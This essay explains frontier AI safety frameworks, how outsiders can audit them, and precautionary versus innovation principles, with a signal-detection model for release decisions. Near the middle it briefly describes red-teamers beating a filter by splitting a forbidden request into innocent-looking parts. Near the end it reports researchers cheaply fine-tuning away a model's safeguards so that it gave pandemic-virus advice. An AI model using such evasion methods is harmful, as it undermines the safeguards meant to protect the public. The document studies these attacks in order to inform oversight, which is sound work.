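# Precautionary safety frameworks for advanced AI, and how outsiders can check that they exist and are adequate

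## What a safety framework is and what there is to check

A safety framework is a company's written policy for finding, limiting and making decisions about catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. The company lists the dangers it will look for, which usually include help with making biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. It then describes the tests it will run, the protections it will have in place before release, and the conditions under which it will stop. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework.

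These policies apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines them as models that match or exceed the best models of the day, so the category changes as the field advances. US state laws instead set a fixed threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training.

Training produces a very large file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone who gets hold of the weights can run the model without the company's filters, and can often retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. So a framework has to deal with theft of the weights as well as use of the model. Deployment means putting a model to use, either externally (release to customers or the public) or internally (use by the company's own staff), and a dangerous model can do harm before any external release.

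### If this ability appears, then this safeguard

Most frameworks rest on conditional promises. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development until they are. In the paper's example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, ordinary users must not be able to get that help from it easily. The ability in the "if" half is a capability threshold. Safeguards are any measures that lower risk, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests, monitoring users, and securing the model's weights.

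To make such a promise usable, a company first works out how a model could cause severe harm and what minimum capabilities it would need to do so. The company then needs a test for those capabilities, called an evaluation. In the weapons example, the ideal evaluation would give determined amateurs the model and some basic equipment, and see whether they managed to make and release a weapon. Nobody can run that test, so evaluators use laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes or, more often, biology and chemistry questions that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is unlikely to be a competent weapons adviser, but passing them only means that this test can no longer rule out the danger.

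If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, what the developer should hold off on depends on which safeguard is missing. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, the research group that first proposed such policies, uses bioweapons as an example. If the developer cannot stop users from getting the model's help with bioweapons, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot protect the weights from theft, it should secure them as well as it can and build no more models with that ability until its security is adequate. Once the safeguards are in place, the company assesses the risk that remains, called the residual risk. It may do so in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

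One reason for a company to bind itself this way is that people who disagree about AI can agree to the same conditional commitment. Someone who expects dangerous abilities next year expects to need the safeguards then, while someone who thinks they will never come expects to pay for little more than the tests. A framework helps with planning as well, because a company that forecasts when its models will cross a threshold knows when its security team must be ready. METR also wanted frameworks to give regulators tried practices to start from. It expected voluntary commitments alone to be insufficient.

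### What makes a framework precautionary

A safety framework is precautionary when it requires a company to act before there is proof that its model is dangerous. This is the idea behind the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. A conditional promise isn't necessarily precautionary, because if the company waits for proof that its model can help build a weapon, the safeguards will come after the danger. Whether a framework is precautionary depends on a few drafting choices.

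The most important choice is where to put the trigger. The UK government suggested "buffer" thresholds, set below the level that causes real concern, so that a company is very unlikely to reach the dangerous level before it has acted. Google DeepMind built its first framework around the same idea. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes how the company would run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. If a model passed one of these evaluations, the company would start its plan for safeguards.

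Another question is what a framework requires when test results are inconclusive. In 2025, several developers announced either that new models had triggered early warnings or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. They applied the stronger safeguards anyway, "as a precautionary measure" in the words of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If their frameworks had required stronger safeguards only after a finding that a model had crossed the threshold, the developers who were unsure could have released their models with the old safeguards. The drawback of acting early is that some models will have heavy safeguards they never needed.

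A precautionary framework also needs a default for what happens if the safeguards aren't ready in time. The company bears the consequences of the delay if it must pause, but everyone else bears them if it may continue while its engineers catch up.

### From company policy to law

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the commitment to pause training or delay deployment whenever the company's models outpace its safety procedures as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. Five weeks after the policy came out, just before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the UK government issued its list of nine practices, including outside testing, protection of model weights and monitoring for misuse. The first was "responsible capability scaling", which involves setting thresholds in advance, matching safeguards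 to each threshold and preparing to pause. The government presented the practices as options and did not require any of them.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote frameworks of their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how the company chose them. The company would proceed only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model at all. However, the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

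Four more companies joined later, and by May 2025 twelve had published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them at the end of that year. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, nine used capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. A company's safety framework therefore may not include a promise to halt either one.

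Legislators began to build on these documents in 2025. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, must give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one from January 2026. According to *United States*, a survey of the new rules by the lawyer Tam, New York's act takes effect in January 2027 and the first annual independent audits in Illinois are due in 2028.

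Not all of the companies' promises lasted while the law caught up. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that frameworks had become fuller but had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The frameworks still use if-then commitments, but an outsider has to read the current version to learn what a company now commits to do when a condition is met.

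### Four questions for an outsider

California's statute requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. These verbs distinguish having a framework from following it, but none concerns whether the framework is adequate. The Seoul signatories had made a similar distinction when they agreed to explain what part outsiders play in assessing a framework's adequacy and, separately, the company's adherence to it. A framework can also exist without promising anything definite, so outsiders have four things to check: whether a framework exists, whether it makes definite commitments, whether the company follows it, and whether it is adequate.

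- **Does it exist?** An existence check establishes that the framework, or a safeguard named in it, is really there, applies to the model in question and is in force.
- **What does it commit the company to?** The reviewer reads the text for duties definite enough that two people with the same facts would agree on whether the company had met them.
- **Is it followed?** A compliance review compares the company's conduct with its text.
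- **Is it enough?** An adequacy review judges whether the framework and its safeguards, if followed, would keep risk acceptably low.

Confirming that a safety framework exists tells an outsider little about whether it is adequate. For example, an invented company, Larkmoor AI, has a framework on its website, dated this year, that covers the model now on sale. Its central passage states that where a model shows concerning abilities, Larkmoor "may consider further safeguards as appropriate", which the company could not breach whatever it did. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found similar wording in real frameworks. Most of the twelve published frameworks attached phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to significant actions, including pausing.

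After criticism, Larkmoor rewrites the passage to say that before every release it will put a fixed set of laboratory questions to the finished model. If the model answers more than half of them as well as a trained biologist would, Larkmoor will delay release until a filter screens every conversation for weapons requests. This is a real commitment, but the engineers run the questions on the model two months before it is finished, and the sales team has the filter switched off for large customers who complain that it is slow. Nobody can detect either breach by reading the published text.

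*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that the people who implement a framework know things that customers and governments do not, and that the company's own board, senior managers and most other employees may not know either.

Suppose Larkmoor fixes both faults and now does exactly what its framework says. It hires a red team, testers who try to break the safeguards. Within an afternoon they get the forbidden help by splitting one request into a dozen innocent-looking ones. The framework exists, its duties are definite and the company follows them, but the risk is about as high as before.

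A company can do well on a later question without doing well on the earlier ones. It might have excellent safeguards and no published framework, so its users are safer than Larkmoor's but outsiders have nothing to hold it to next year. A good answer to one question also doesn't answer the others. The study by Stelling and colleagues scored the written commitments in the twelve frameworks between 8% and 34% against practices from other high-risk industries, and it lists as a limitation that these commitments may not reflect what companies do. There is much less evidence about what companies do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few external assessments of compliance, partly because there are no standardised outside audits.

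### What auditors mean by a control that works

Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem. They use the term "control" for any routine step that prevents or catches errors. For example, a company may require a second manager to approve every payment above $10,000, so that no employee can pay a fake supplier alone. An auditor can check this rule in three ways, and it can fail each check independently.

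To check whether the control is in place, the auditor follows a single payment from invoice to bank and sees whether the software holds the money until a second person approves it.

**Is it well designed?** The auditor assumes the rule is followed exactly and looks for a way around it. For example, an employee could avoid needing the second manager's approval by splitting a $27,000 invoice into three of $9,000.

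**Did it operate?** The auditor checks this by sampling payments from the whole year and comparing each approval with the records. They might find that the approvals were in order until August, when the second manager went on holiday and left a colleague the password.

The SEC, the US securities regulator, published an audit standard in 2004 with separate headings for testing design and testing operation. The two tests also require different evidence. Open Exam Prep's *4.2 Internal Control Design and Operating Effectiveness*, a study guide for trainee auditors, says that a sound design, properly installed, does not prove that a control worked all year, and that asking the staff is not enough. The auditor has to inspect records, watch the work or redo it. Brian Christensen of the consulting firm Protiviti told Compliance Week that "it's not satisfactory to say someone is doing it."

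Larkmoor's filter fits the same scheme. To learn whether it is in place, a reviewer sends a forbidden request through every route that customers use, including the one for large accounts. The reviewer tests the design with red-team attacks and checks several months of logs to see whether the filter stayed on. The scheme works equally well for a committee that can block releases. The reviewer checks whether it has members, whether its veto binds the chief executive, and whether it met before each release that year. One method Homewood and colleagues consider for compliance reviews is to translate the whole framework into a list of such controls and check each one.

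The comparison is weakest on design. An auditor who doubts the payment rule can compare it with a long record of actual frauds, and knows roughly how large an error would matter. There is no such record of AI-assisted catastrophes. Unlike operators in aviation and nuclear power, AI companies also seldom put a number on their risk tolerance, the most risk they will accept, in their safety frameworks. A reviewer of Larkmoor's filter can measure how often it fails, but still has to decide how many failures would be too many.

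## Deciding how much precaution to require

How many failures are too many depends on how much harm a failure would do and on what the company gives up to prevent it. A framework that holds back every model whose safety is in doubt will hold back many harmless ones. People who invoke the precautionary principle disagree about how much that matters, and the principle has more than twenty definitions. It emerged in West Germany in the 1970s in response to problems such as acid rain and the pollution of the North Sea. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, picks out three definitions and calls them, from least to most strict, weak, strong and super-strong.

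### Three forms of the principle

The standard text for the weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full certainty as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures". On Kaivanto's reading of "cost-effective", this doesn't oblige anyone to take a measure that costs more than it is worth.

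The strong form comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in January 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the meeting and published the resulting statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). In it, the participants call for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and place the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The organisers explained that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". The participants also objected that cost-benefit analysis gives new products the benefit of the doubt.

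Kaivanto takes the super-strong form from testimony about cloning. In January 2002 Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, asked US senators to ban cloning human beings and to put at least a moratorium on cloning embryos for research. In his statement, printed in *Senate Hearing 107-541*, he called for stopping any activity that carries an uncertain risk of significant damage "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

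| | Weak (Rio) | Strong (Wingspread) | Super-strong (Blackwelder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Threat of serious or irreversible damage | Threat of any harm to health or the environment | Risk of significant damage whose nature or likelihood is uncertain |
| Burden of proof | Not assigned | On whoever proposes the activity | On whoever proposes the activity |
| Standard of proof | None set, but full certainty is not needed before acting | None set | Evidence that the damage will not occur |
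| Do costs count? | Yes | Not mentioned | No |

Suppose Larkmoor, the invented company from the previous section, wants to release a new model. The model answers slightly more than half of the biology questions as well as a trained biologist, so Larkmoor can't rule out that it would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, though nobody has shown that it would. Fitting the conversation filter to the model would take six weeks, while a proper laboratory trial with novices would take a year.

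Under the weak form, Larkmoor fits the filter now, because an epidemic would be serious and irreversible, six weeks is a small sacrifice, and the lack of proof is no reason to wait. Whether Larkmoor must also hold the model back for the year-long trial depends on how burdensome the trial would be and how much risk it would remove. If the evidence stays evenly balanced, the weak form doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't assign the burden of proof to anyone.

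The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the developer. Larkmoor has to make a case for the model before releasing it, and must show that any filter it relies on works. The Wingspread statement also requires a look at "the full range of alternatives, including no action", so Larkmoor would have to consider not releasing the model. The statement doesn't set a standard of proof, so one reviewer might accept a month of red-team attacks while another might insist on the laboratory trial.

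Larkmoor cannot release the model under the super-strong form, with or without the filter. Even if every novice failed in the year-long trial, the result would make harm unlikely but wouldn't show that it will not occur. Kaivanto points out that a literal reading requires 100% certainty, which is stricter than the "beyond a reasonable doubt" required for a criminal conviction. No test of a general-purpose model could provide that certainty, so the super-strong form amounts to a ban on releasing such models.

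The two forms also have different triggers. If the only worry about the model were that it sometimes gives poor advice on treating a cold, the weak form wouldn't apply, because the harm is neither serious nor irreversible. The strong form would still apply, because it has no minimum level of harm.

### The innovation principle

Critics of precaution advocate an "innovation principle". In 2013 the European Risk Forum, an industry group, asked the heads of the EU institutions to assess and address the effect on innovation in every policy or regulatory decision. According to the OECD's *The PP and innovation*, this principle is not anchored in law, whereas the precautionary principle is part of an EU treaty.

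It too comes in weak and strong forms. In the weak form, officials considering blocking a product must count the benefits that people would lose if it turned out to be safe. This is compatible with the Rio text, which already requires measures to be worth their cost. For Larkmoor, it means putting a value on the six-week delay.

The strong reading reverses the burden of proof. Kaivanto's example is a report against precaution in AI policy by a US think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2019). The report draws on the writer Adam Thierer's idea of "permissionless innovation", under which a new technology goes ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and society deals with any problems later. Larkmoor could then release the model today without the filter, because nobody has made that case. Kaivanto calls this the mirror image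 of super-strong precaution. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) also presents a choice between two legal defaults, a red light and a green light, though it accepts that many hybrids are possible.

The strong reading still has supporters. In its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding the European Innovation Act* (2025), the think tank ITIF asked the Commission to replace the precautionary principle with the innovation principle in digital regulation, and suggested writing the new principle into the EU's treaties. ITIF argues that this would balance risk and opportunity better. But it also wants regulators to base protective measures on "concrete evidence of harm", which for a catastrophic risk may not exist until the catastrophe has happened.

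People who hold the strong forms of the two principles have little to discuss with each other. The weak forms both call for weighing the harm of blocking something safe against the harm of allowing something dangerous, and Kaivanto's main contribution is a method for doing this.

### Where to put the cut-off

Kaivanto borrows the method from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling signal from noise. If a company's evaluations gave each model a single danger score, the company could block every model that scored above some cut-off and release the rest. Dangerous models would tend to score higher than safe ones, but the scores would overlap, so any cut-off would produce errors. A lower cut-off would block more safe models (false positives) but release fewer dangerous ones (false negatives).

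At any given score, blocking is the better bet if the probability that the model is dangerous, multiplied by the cost of missing the danger, exceeds the probability that it is safe, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. The best cut-off, *x\**, is the score at which the two sides are equal. Kaivanto assumes that the scores of safe models form a bell curve centred on 0, and that those of dangerous models form a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. With the width set to 1, the formula is:

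$$x^* = \frac{1}{d'}\left[\ln\frac{C_{FP}-C_{TN}}{C_{FN}-C_{TP}} + \ln\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{dangerous})}\right] + \frac{d'}{2}$$

- **C_FP − C_TN** is the extra cost of blocking a safe model rather than releasing it, such as lost benefits and delay.
- **C_FN − C_TP** is the extra cost of releasing a dangerous model rather than blocking it.
- **P(safe)** and **P(dangerous)** are the prior probabilities, meaning how likely each is before anyone sees the score.
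- **d′**, the discriminability, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It describes how well the tests tell dangerous models from safe ones.

If both errors are equally bad and danger is as likely as safety, both logarithms are zero and the cut-off is *d′*/2, halfway between the curves. The cut-off moves left as missing a danger becomes worse, so the company blocks more, and moves right as danger becomes rarer. Both shifts are inversely proportional to *d′*, so the severity of the errors and the probability of danger affect the cut-off more when the tests are poor.

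### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one, and that one model in ten is dangerous. The first logarithm is then ln(1/100), or about −4.61, and the second is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. Their sum is about −2.41.

With weak tests (*d′* = 1), the cut-off is −2.41 + 0.5 = −1.91, and a randomly chosen dangerous model would outscore a randomly chosen safe one only 76% of the time. With much better tests (*d′* = 3), the cut-off is −2.41/3 + 1.5 = 0.70, and the dangerous model would score higher 98% of the time. The table shows the results for 1,000 models, 900 of them safe, and counts each safe model wrongly blocked as one unit of loss.

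| | *d′* = 1 | *d′* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off | −1.91 | 0.70 |
| Safe models held back | 97.2% | 24.3% |
| Dangerous models released | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Total cost of errors | 893 | 325 |

Blocking all 1,000 models without testing any would mean a loss of 900 units. The weak tests reduce that loss by less than 1%, while the good tests reduce it by almost two-thirds. A company with weak tests can therefore follow the best possible rule and still do hardly better than a blanket ban.

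A larger number of dangerous models are released with the good tests than with the weak ones. This is because the only way to catch nearly all the dangerous models with weak tests is to block nearly every model. Good tests make it worth releasing most of the safe models, even though a few dangerous ones are released too. Someone who judged a company only by how many dangerous models it released would therefore prefer the weak tests.

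The example also shows the danger of basing such decisions on the usual standard of scientific proof. Many fields conventionally accept a false alarm 5% of the time, whatever the stakes. If the company with weak tests set its cut-off that way, it would release about 74 of the 100 dangerous models, with losses totalling around 7,450 units. Kaivanto describes the precautionary principle as a correction to thresholds that scientists choose without regard to the consequences. It prompts policymakers to take those consequences into account.

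### Red, amber and green

At the extremes, the best cut-off lies so far to one side that almost no score could change the decision. At one extreme, which Kaivanto calls the red zone, a missed danger would do so much harm, or the tests are so poor, that the regulator should intervene without waiting for better science. The weak precautionary principle applies here. At the other extreme, the green zone, the regulator should let the product go ahead despite some uncertainty, as the weak innovation principle recommends. The two principles are compatible because they cover opposite ends of the same scale. In the amber zone between them, the scores can still change the decision, and Kaivanto advises waiting and monitoring.

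The regulator's tolerance for surprise determines how close to the extreme a case must be to count as red. With the margin Kaivanto uses for illustration, a case is red only if the best rule would block at least about 99.6% of safe models. The example with *d′* = 1 is therefore still amber, even though the company holds back 97% of its safe models. It would turn red if *d′* fell below about 0.8. So a policy labelled "amber", or "wait and monitor", can be much more restrictive than the label suggests.

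The zone also depends on which measure the regulator is considering, since a needless ban does more harm than a needless filter. Suppose that fitting an unnecessary filter does only a hundredth as much harm as blocking a safe model, and that the filter prevents four-fifths of the harm from a dangerous one. With the same weak tests, the cut-off for fitting the filter is about −6.3, which is deep in the red zone, so every model should get the filter whatever its score. Once the filter is on, a dangerous model that the tests miss does 20 units of harm instead of 100, and the share of safe models that the company should still block falls from 97% to about 62%. A framework can therefore require safeguards that do little harm when unnecessary on very thin evidence, and halt models only on stronger evidence.

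Even in the red zone, a measure is justified only if its benefits exceed its costs, including any new risks it creates. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, some substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals. Others were far more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poor countries. In the formula, such risks raise the cost of intervening and move the cut-off to the right.

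Irreversibility, by contrast, is a reason to require more precaution. If the tests are likely to improve, a company can wait and decide later with a higher *d′*. It loses that chance if it releases a dangerous model in a form it can't recall, for example by publishing the weights. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open a quasi-option value, and Kaivanto adds it to the cost of wrongly allowing a dangerous product. This value is a reason to be stricter about publishing weights than about offering the same model through a service that the company can switch off.

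### Sandboxes and general-purpose models

Regulators have options between banning a technology and allowing it outright, though much of the debate treats these as the only two choices. The OECD illustrates the problem by imagining a modern regulator who must decide whether to approve the first steam engine, knowing that it will lead both to global warming and to an immense rise in living standards. Neither a ban nor full approval seems right, and the regulator might instead allow the engine on a small scale, watch what happens and adjust the rules.

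In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries out its product on real users under the regulator's supervision, usually for about six months and sometimes with temporary exemptions from the rules. The UK's financial regulator popularised the term with a scheme it launched in 2016, and by 2024 there were 142 open sandboxes worldwide. In May 2024 the UK's medicines regulator opened one for AI medical devices. The EU AI Act, as passed that year, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox by August 2026. The Commission has since proposed common EU principles for sandboxes (Europalov, *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon*, 2026).

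Kaivanto's model helps explain the appeal of sandboxes. A sandbox limits the number of users and the length of the trial, and therefore the damage a mistake can do, which keeps the decision in the amber zone. The regulator also learns how serious the errors would be and how to recognise a dangerous product, which raises *d′*. For an AI tool that reads chest X-rays, for example, the regulator can list the ways it might fail, estimate the harm from each and compare possible remedies.

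Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model. The same model might draft a letter, make phone calls or operate any system connected to the internet. Some users will misuse it by accident and others on purpose, and some will combine it with other tools in ways its developer never considered. Copies can also run on private computers in other countries, beyond the reach of the regulator who set the limits. Without a list of uses, nobody can list the possible errors or put their costs into the formula. Kaivanto concludes that sandboxes for general-purpose models would need a different justification, not that they are impossible.

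This objection is strongest against a single verdict on a whole model. The if-then commitments in safety frameworks address narrower questions, such as whether a model helps novices make biological weapons and whether a filter should block that help. For such questions, the formula's inputs are at least imaginable. But a company could answer all of them well and still miss a danger that wasn't on its list.

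### Where the numbers come from

The formula is only as reliable as its inputs, and Kaivanto concedes that opposing interest groups will contest all of them. The company that makes the model and the people who live near its users won't agree on how bad a false alarm is. If a missed danger in the example were 10 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 100, the company with weak tests would hold back 35% of its safe models instead of 97%.

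Prior probabilities are at least as hard to settle. There is no scientific consensus on how likely an AI catastrophe is, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, acknowledge while arguing that states must act anyway. With the costs fixed at 100 to 1, the share of safe models that a company should hold back varies enormously with the prior:

| Prior probability that a model is dangerous | Safe models held back, *d′* = 1 | Safe models held back, *d′* = 3 |
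|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 24% |
| 1% | 31% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |

When tests are weak, two reasonable people whose prior probabilities that a model is dangerous are 10% and 0.1% would adopt almost opposite policies. The person with the 0.1% prior would release 96% of the dangerous models and, by their own estimate, be right to do so. Good tests make the two policies more similar, but some difference remains.

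If the tests are worthless (*d′* = 0), anyone who puts the probability of danger above 1 in 101 should block everything, and anyone who puts it lower should release everything. Kaivanto uses this to explain why the debate polarises. People who distrust the scientists doing the testing behave as though *d′* were zero, and decide based on what they already believed about costs and risks.

The value of *d′* is also uncertain. To measure it, evaluators would need scores from both safe models and models known to be dangerous, but for catastrophic harms they have only stand-ins for the dangerous ones. Kaivanto notes that researchers who aren't independent may game the process, which lowers *d′*. A company that tests its own models has an incentive to believe that its tests are good.

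Some people refuse to weigh the costs at all. Psychologists use the term "protected values" for things that a person won't trade for any amount of something else. Someone who regards all species as sacred, for example, won't accept the extinction of one for any economic gain. In the formula, this is an infinite cost. If only the cost of a missed danger is infinite, the cut-off goes to minus infinity and the company blocks everything, as under the super-strong form. If someone else also puts an infinite value on the freedom to innovate, the formula gives no answer. Kaivanto therefore requires all costs to be finite, which keeps the model consistent but leaves out some of the people whose disagreement it is meant to resolve.

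For the worst risks, insisting on treating harms as finite may not change much. Suppose a missed danger is a million times as bad as a false alarm, which is not excessive if the danger is a pandemic that kills millions of people. With a 10% prior and good tests (*d′* = 3), the company should still hold back 99% of its safe models. To hold back only 24%, as in the earlier example, it would need tests with a *d′* of about 5.6.

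## Arguments for and against precaution in frontier AI

When a missed danger could kill millions of people, the right amount of precaution depends mostly on whether the danger is plausible enough to count and what people give up by guarding against it. Much of the argument about precaution in AI is about these two questions. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, made the best-known argument against the precautionary principle and later defended part of it.

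### Risks on every side

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle cannot guide decisions, because it forbids every option. In the cases regulators face, any action might cause harm, and so might doing nothing.

Requiring a company to prove its choice harmless can rule out both releasing a model and withholding it. Suppose a new model would help hospitals catch cancers earlier, but someone might also use it to make a pathogen. If the company holds the model back for a year, some patients will die of cancers that doctors could have treated.

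People still feel that the principle gives clear advice, which Sunstein attributes to habits of mind. People mind losses more than missed gains, and tend to think of nature as benign and new technology as the source of danger. They also judge a risk by how easily an example comes to mind, neglect how unlikely it is, and overlook the side effects of regulation. Someone who can picture an engineered plague but not the cancer patients will see only one of Larkmoor's two risks. Other habits favour complacency, though. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) cites the economist John Maynard Keynes's observation that people treat the present as a better guide to the future than it has ever been. They might expect AI to do no horrific harm because earlier technologies did none.

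The paralysis objection, that the precautionary principle forbids every option, applies only to the principle's strong forms. The Rio text avoids it by allowing governments to compare the risks on both sides. The objection doesn't support releasing everything either, since the strong principle forbids that too. But it does mean that a framework's case for delay has to include a comparison between the risk it aims to prevent and the risk of waiting.

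### Catastrophes without probabilities

The comparison is hard under what economists call Knightian uncertainty, when people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2005) proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks of this kind. Regulators may do best to follow "maximin", choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

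The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin with a choice between two gambles. In the first you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the second you receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second looks wiser. Gardiner takes from John Rawls three conditions that make maximin reasonable: there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the extra gains from the risky option, and that option has unacceptable outcomes. He adds that the threat must be realistic, because otherwise any imaginable disaster would justify any precaution.

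AI does not meet the condition about gains well. Sunstein expects that eliminating its worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary benefits to health, safety and wealth. *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, though attractive under some conditions. One problem is that a society facing many possible catastrophes could spend everything on preventing the first few and have nothing left for serious dangers that are 90% likely to happen. Sunstein therefore wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Maximin requires a ban on a technology that might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, but a sensible regulator could refuse to impose one.

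Regulators can often answer those questions without a precise probability. Suppose the six-week delay for Larkmoor's filter costs $50 million and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The filter is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a pandemic by more than 1 in 200,000, so a reviewer only has to judge whether the reduction is plausibly larger than that. If abandoning the model altogether cost $50 billion, it would have to lower the chance by more than 1 in 200, and the same reviewer might have no idea whether it would. Here too, cheap safeguards are easier to justify than a general halt.

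Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman thought that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that his Labradors' choices also imply probabilities, which doesn't make those probabilities well founded. He concedes that pure uncertainty is rare, since regulators can often say at least that a risk lies between, for example, 1% and 5%, and can then weigh costs and benefits in a fairly ordinary way. But where a catastrophe is a genuine possibility, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, for AI as for pandemics, and he accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions.

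Another argument for precaution against catastrophe is political. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, points out that politicians may delay precautions without good reason when the burdens come immediately and the benefits much later. Managers of an AI company have a similar incentive to delay.

### A duty under international law

Sunstein argues that governments may reasonably act on an uncertain catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues argue that they must. They think international law already obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction, although no treaty mentions it. Their argument has four steps:

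1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it reaches beyond the environment. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology contain it, and an EU court has applied it to health and consumer safety.
2. The possibility of extinction counts as a threat of serious or irreversible damage, because many leading experts take it seriously. In one 2022 survey, over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.
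3. The principle requires states to act, and doesn't merely allow them to. In 2011 the international tribunal for the law of the sea linked precaution to a state's duty to supervise its seabed contractors, a duty that applies once there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats that private companies create. The UN's Human Rights Committee said in 2019 that this covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", and in a 2022 case against Australia it considered dangers from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away.

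Other rulings go against the first and third steps. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, that a precautionary approach doesn't in itself reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues admit that reversing the burden lacks enough international support, but they still think it logical for AI because developers should understand the dangers of their products before selling them.

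The human rights step in the argument is also a stretch. The European Court of Human Rights has found duties to protect people living near a waste site and a reservoir, but engineers understand how such sites can kill people. To apply the same reasoning to AI, a court would have to extend it to a danger whose existence experts dispute. The Human Rights Committee's explicit endorsement of precaution also concerned environmental damage and climate change.

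It is much easier to defend the more modest legal claim that countries may require safety frameworks without waiting for scientists to agree. The WTO's Appellate Body has allowed governments to base health measures on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources, and a country could cite this if its requirement drew a trade complaint. Even if the full argument succeeded, human rights law doesn't directly bind companies, so the duty to assess the risk and set up rules for licensing and supervision would fall on states. Druzin and colleagues don't specify what those rules should contain.

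Druzin and colleagues also use Sunstein's work to answer critics who want a cost-benefit test first. They read him as asking only that regulators choose the cheapest effective protection when the risk is catastrophic. His 2024 essay supports their argument less, because in it he recommends comparing costs and benefits, at least roughly, before following maximin.

### Regulating the technology or its uses

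A government could regulate AI models themselves or only how people use them. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that regulators should oversee models from the design stage and license them in advance. They base their case on the nature of general-purpose models. They don't think a large-scale calamity is likely, and they consider extinction even less likely.

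One argument for precaution is that developers can't control how others use a model after its release. Researchers at MIT took a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million and spent about $200 on further training to remove its safeguards. The original model had refused to help someone who wanted to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus, but the altered model gave step-by-step advice. A law against misuse would apply to the person asking, but by then the developer could do nothing to stop them.

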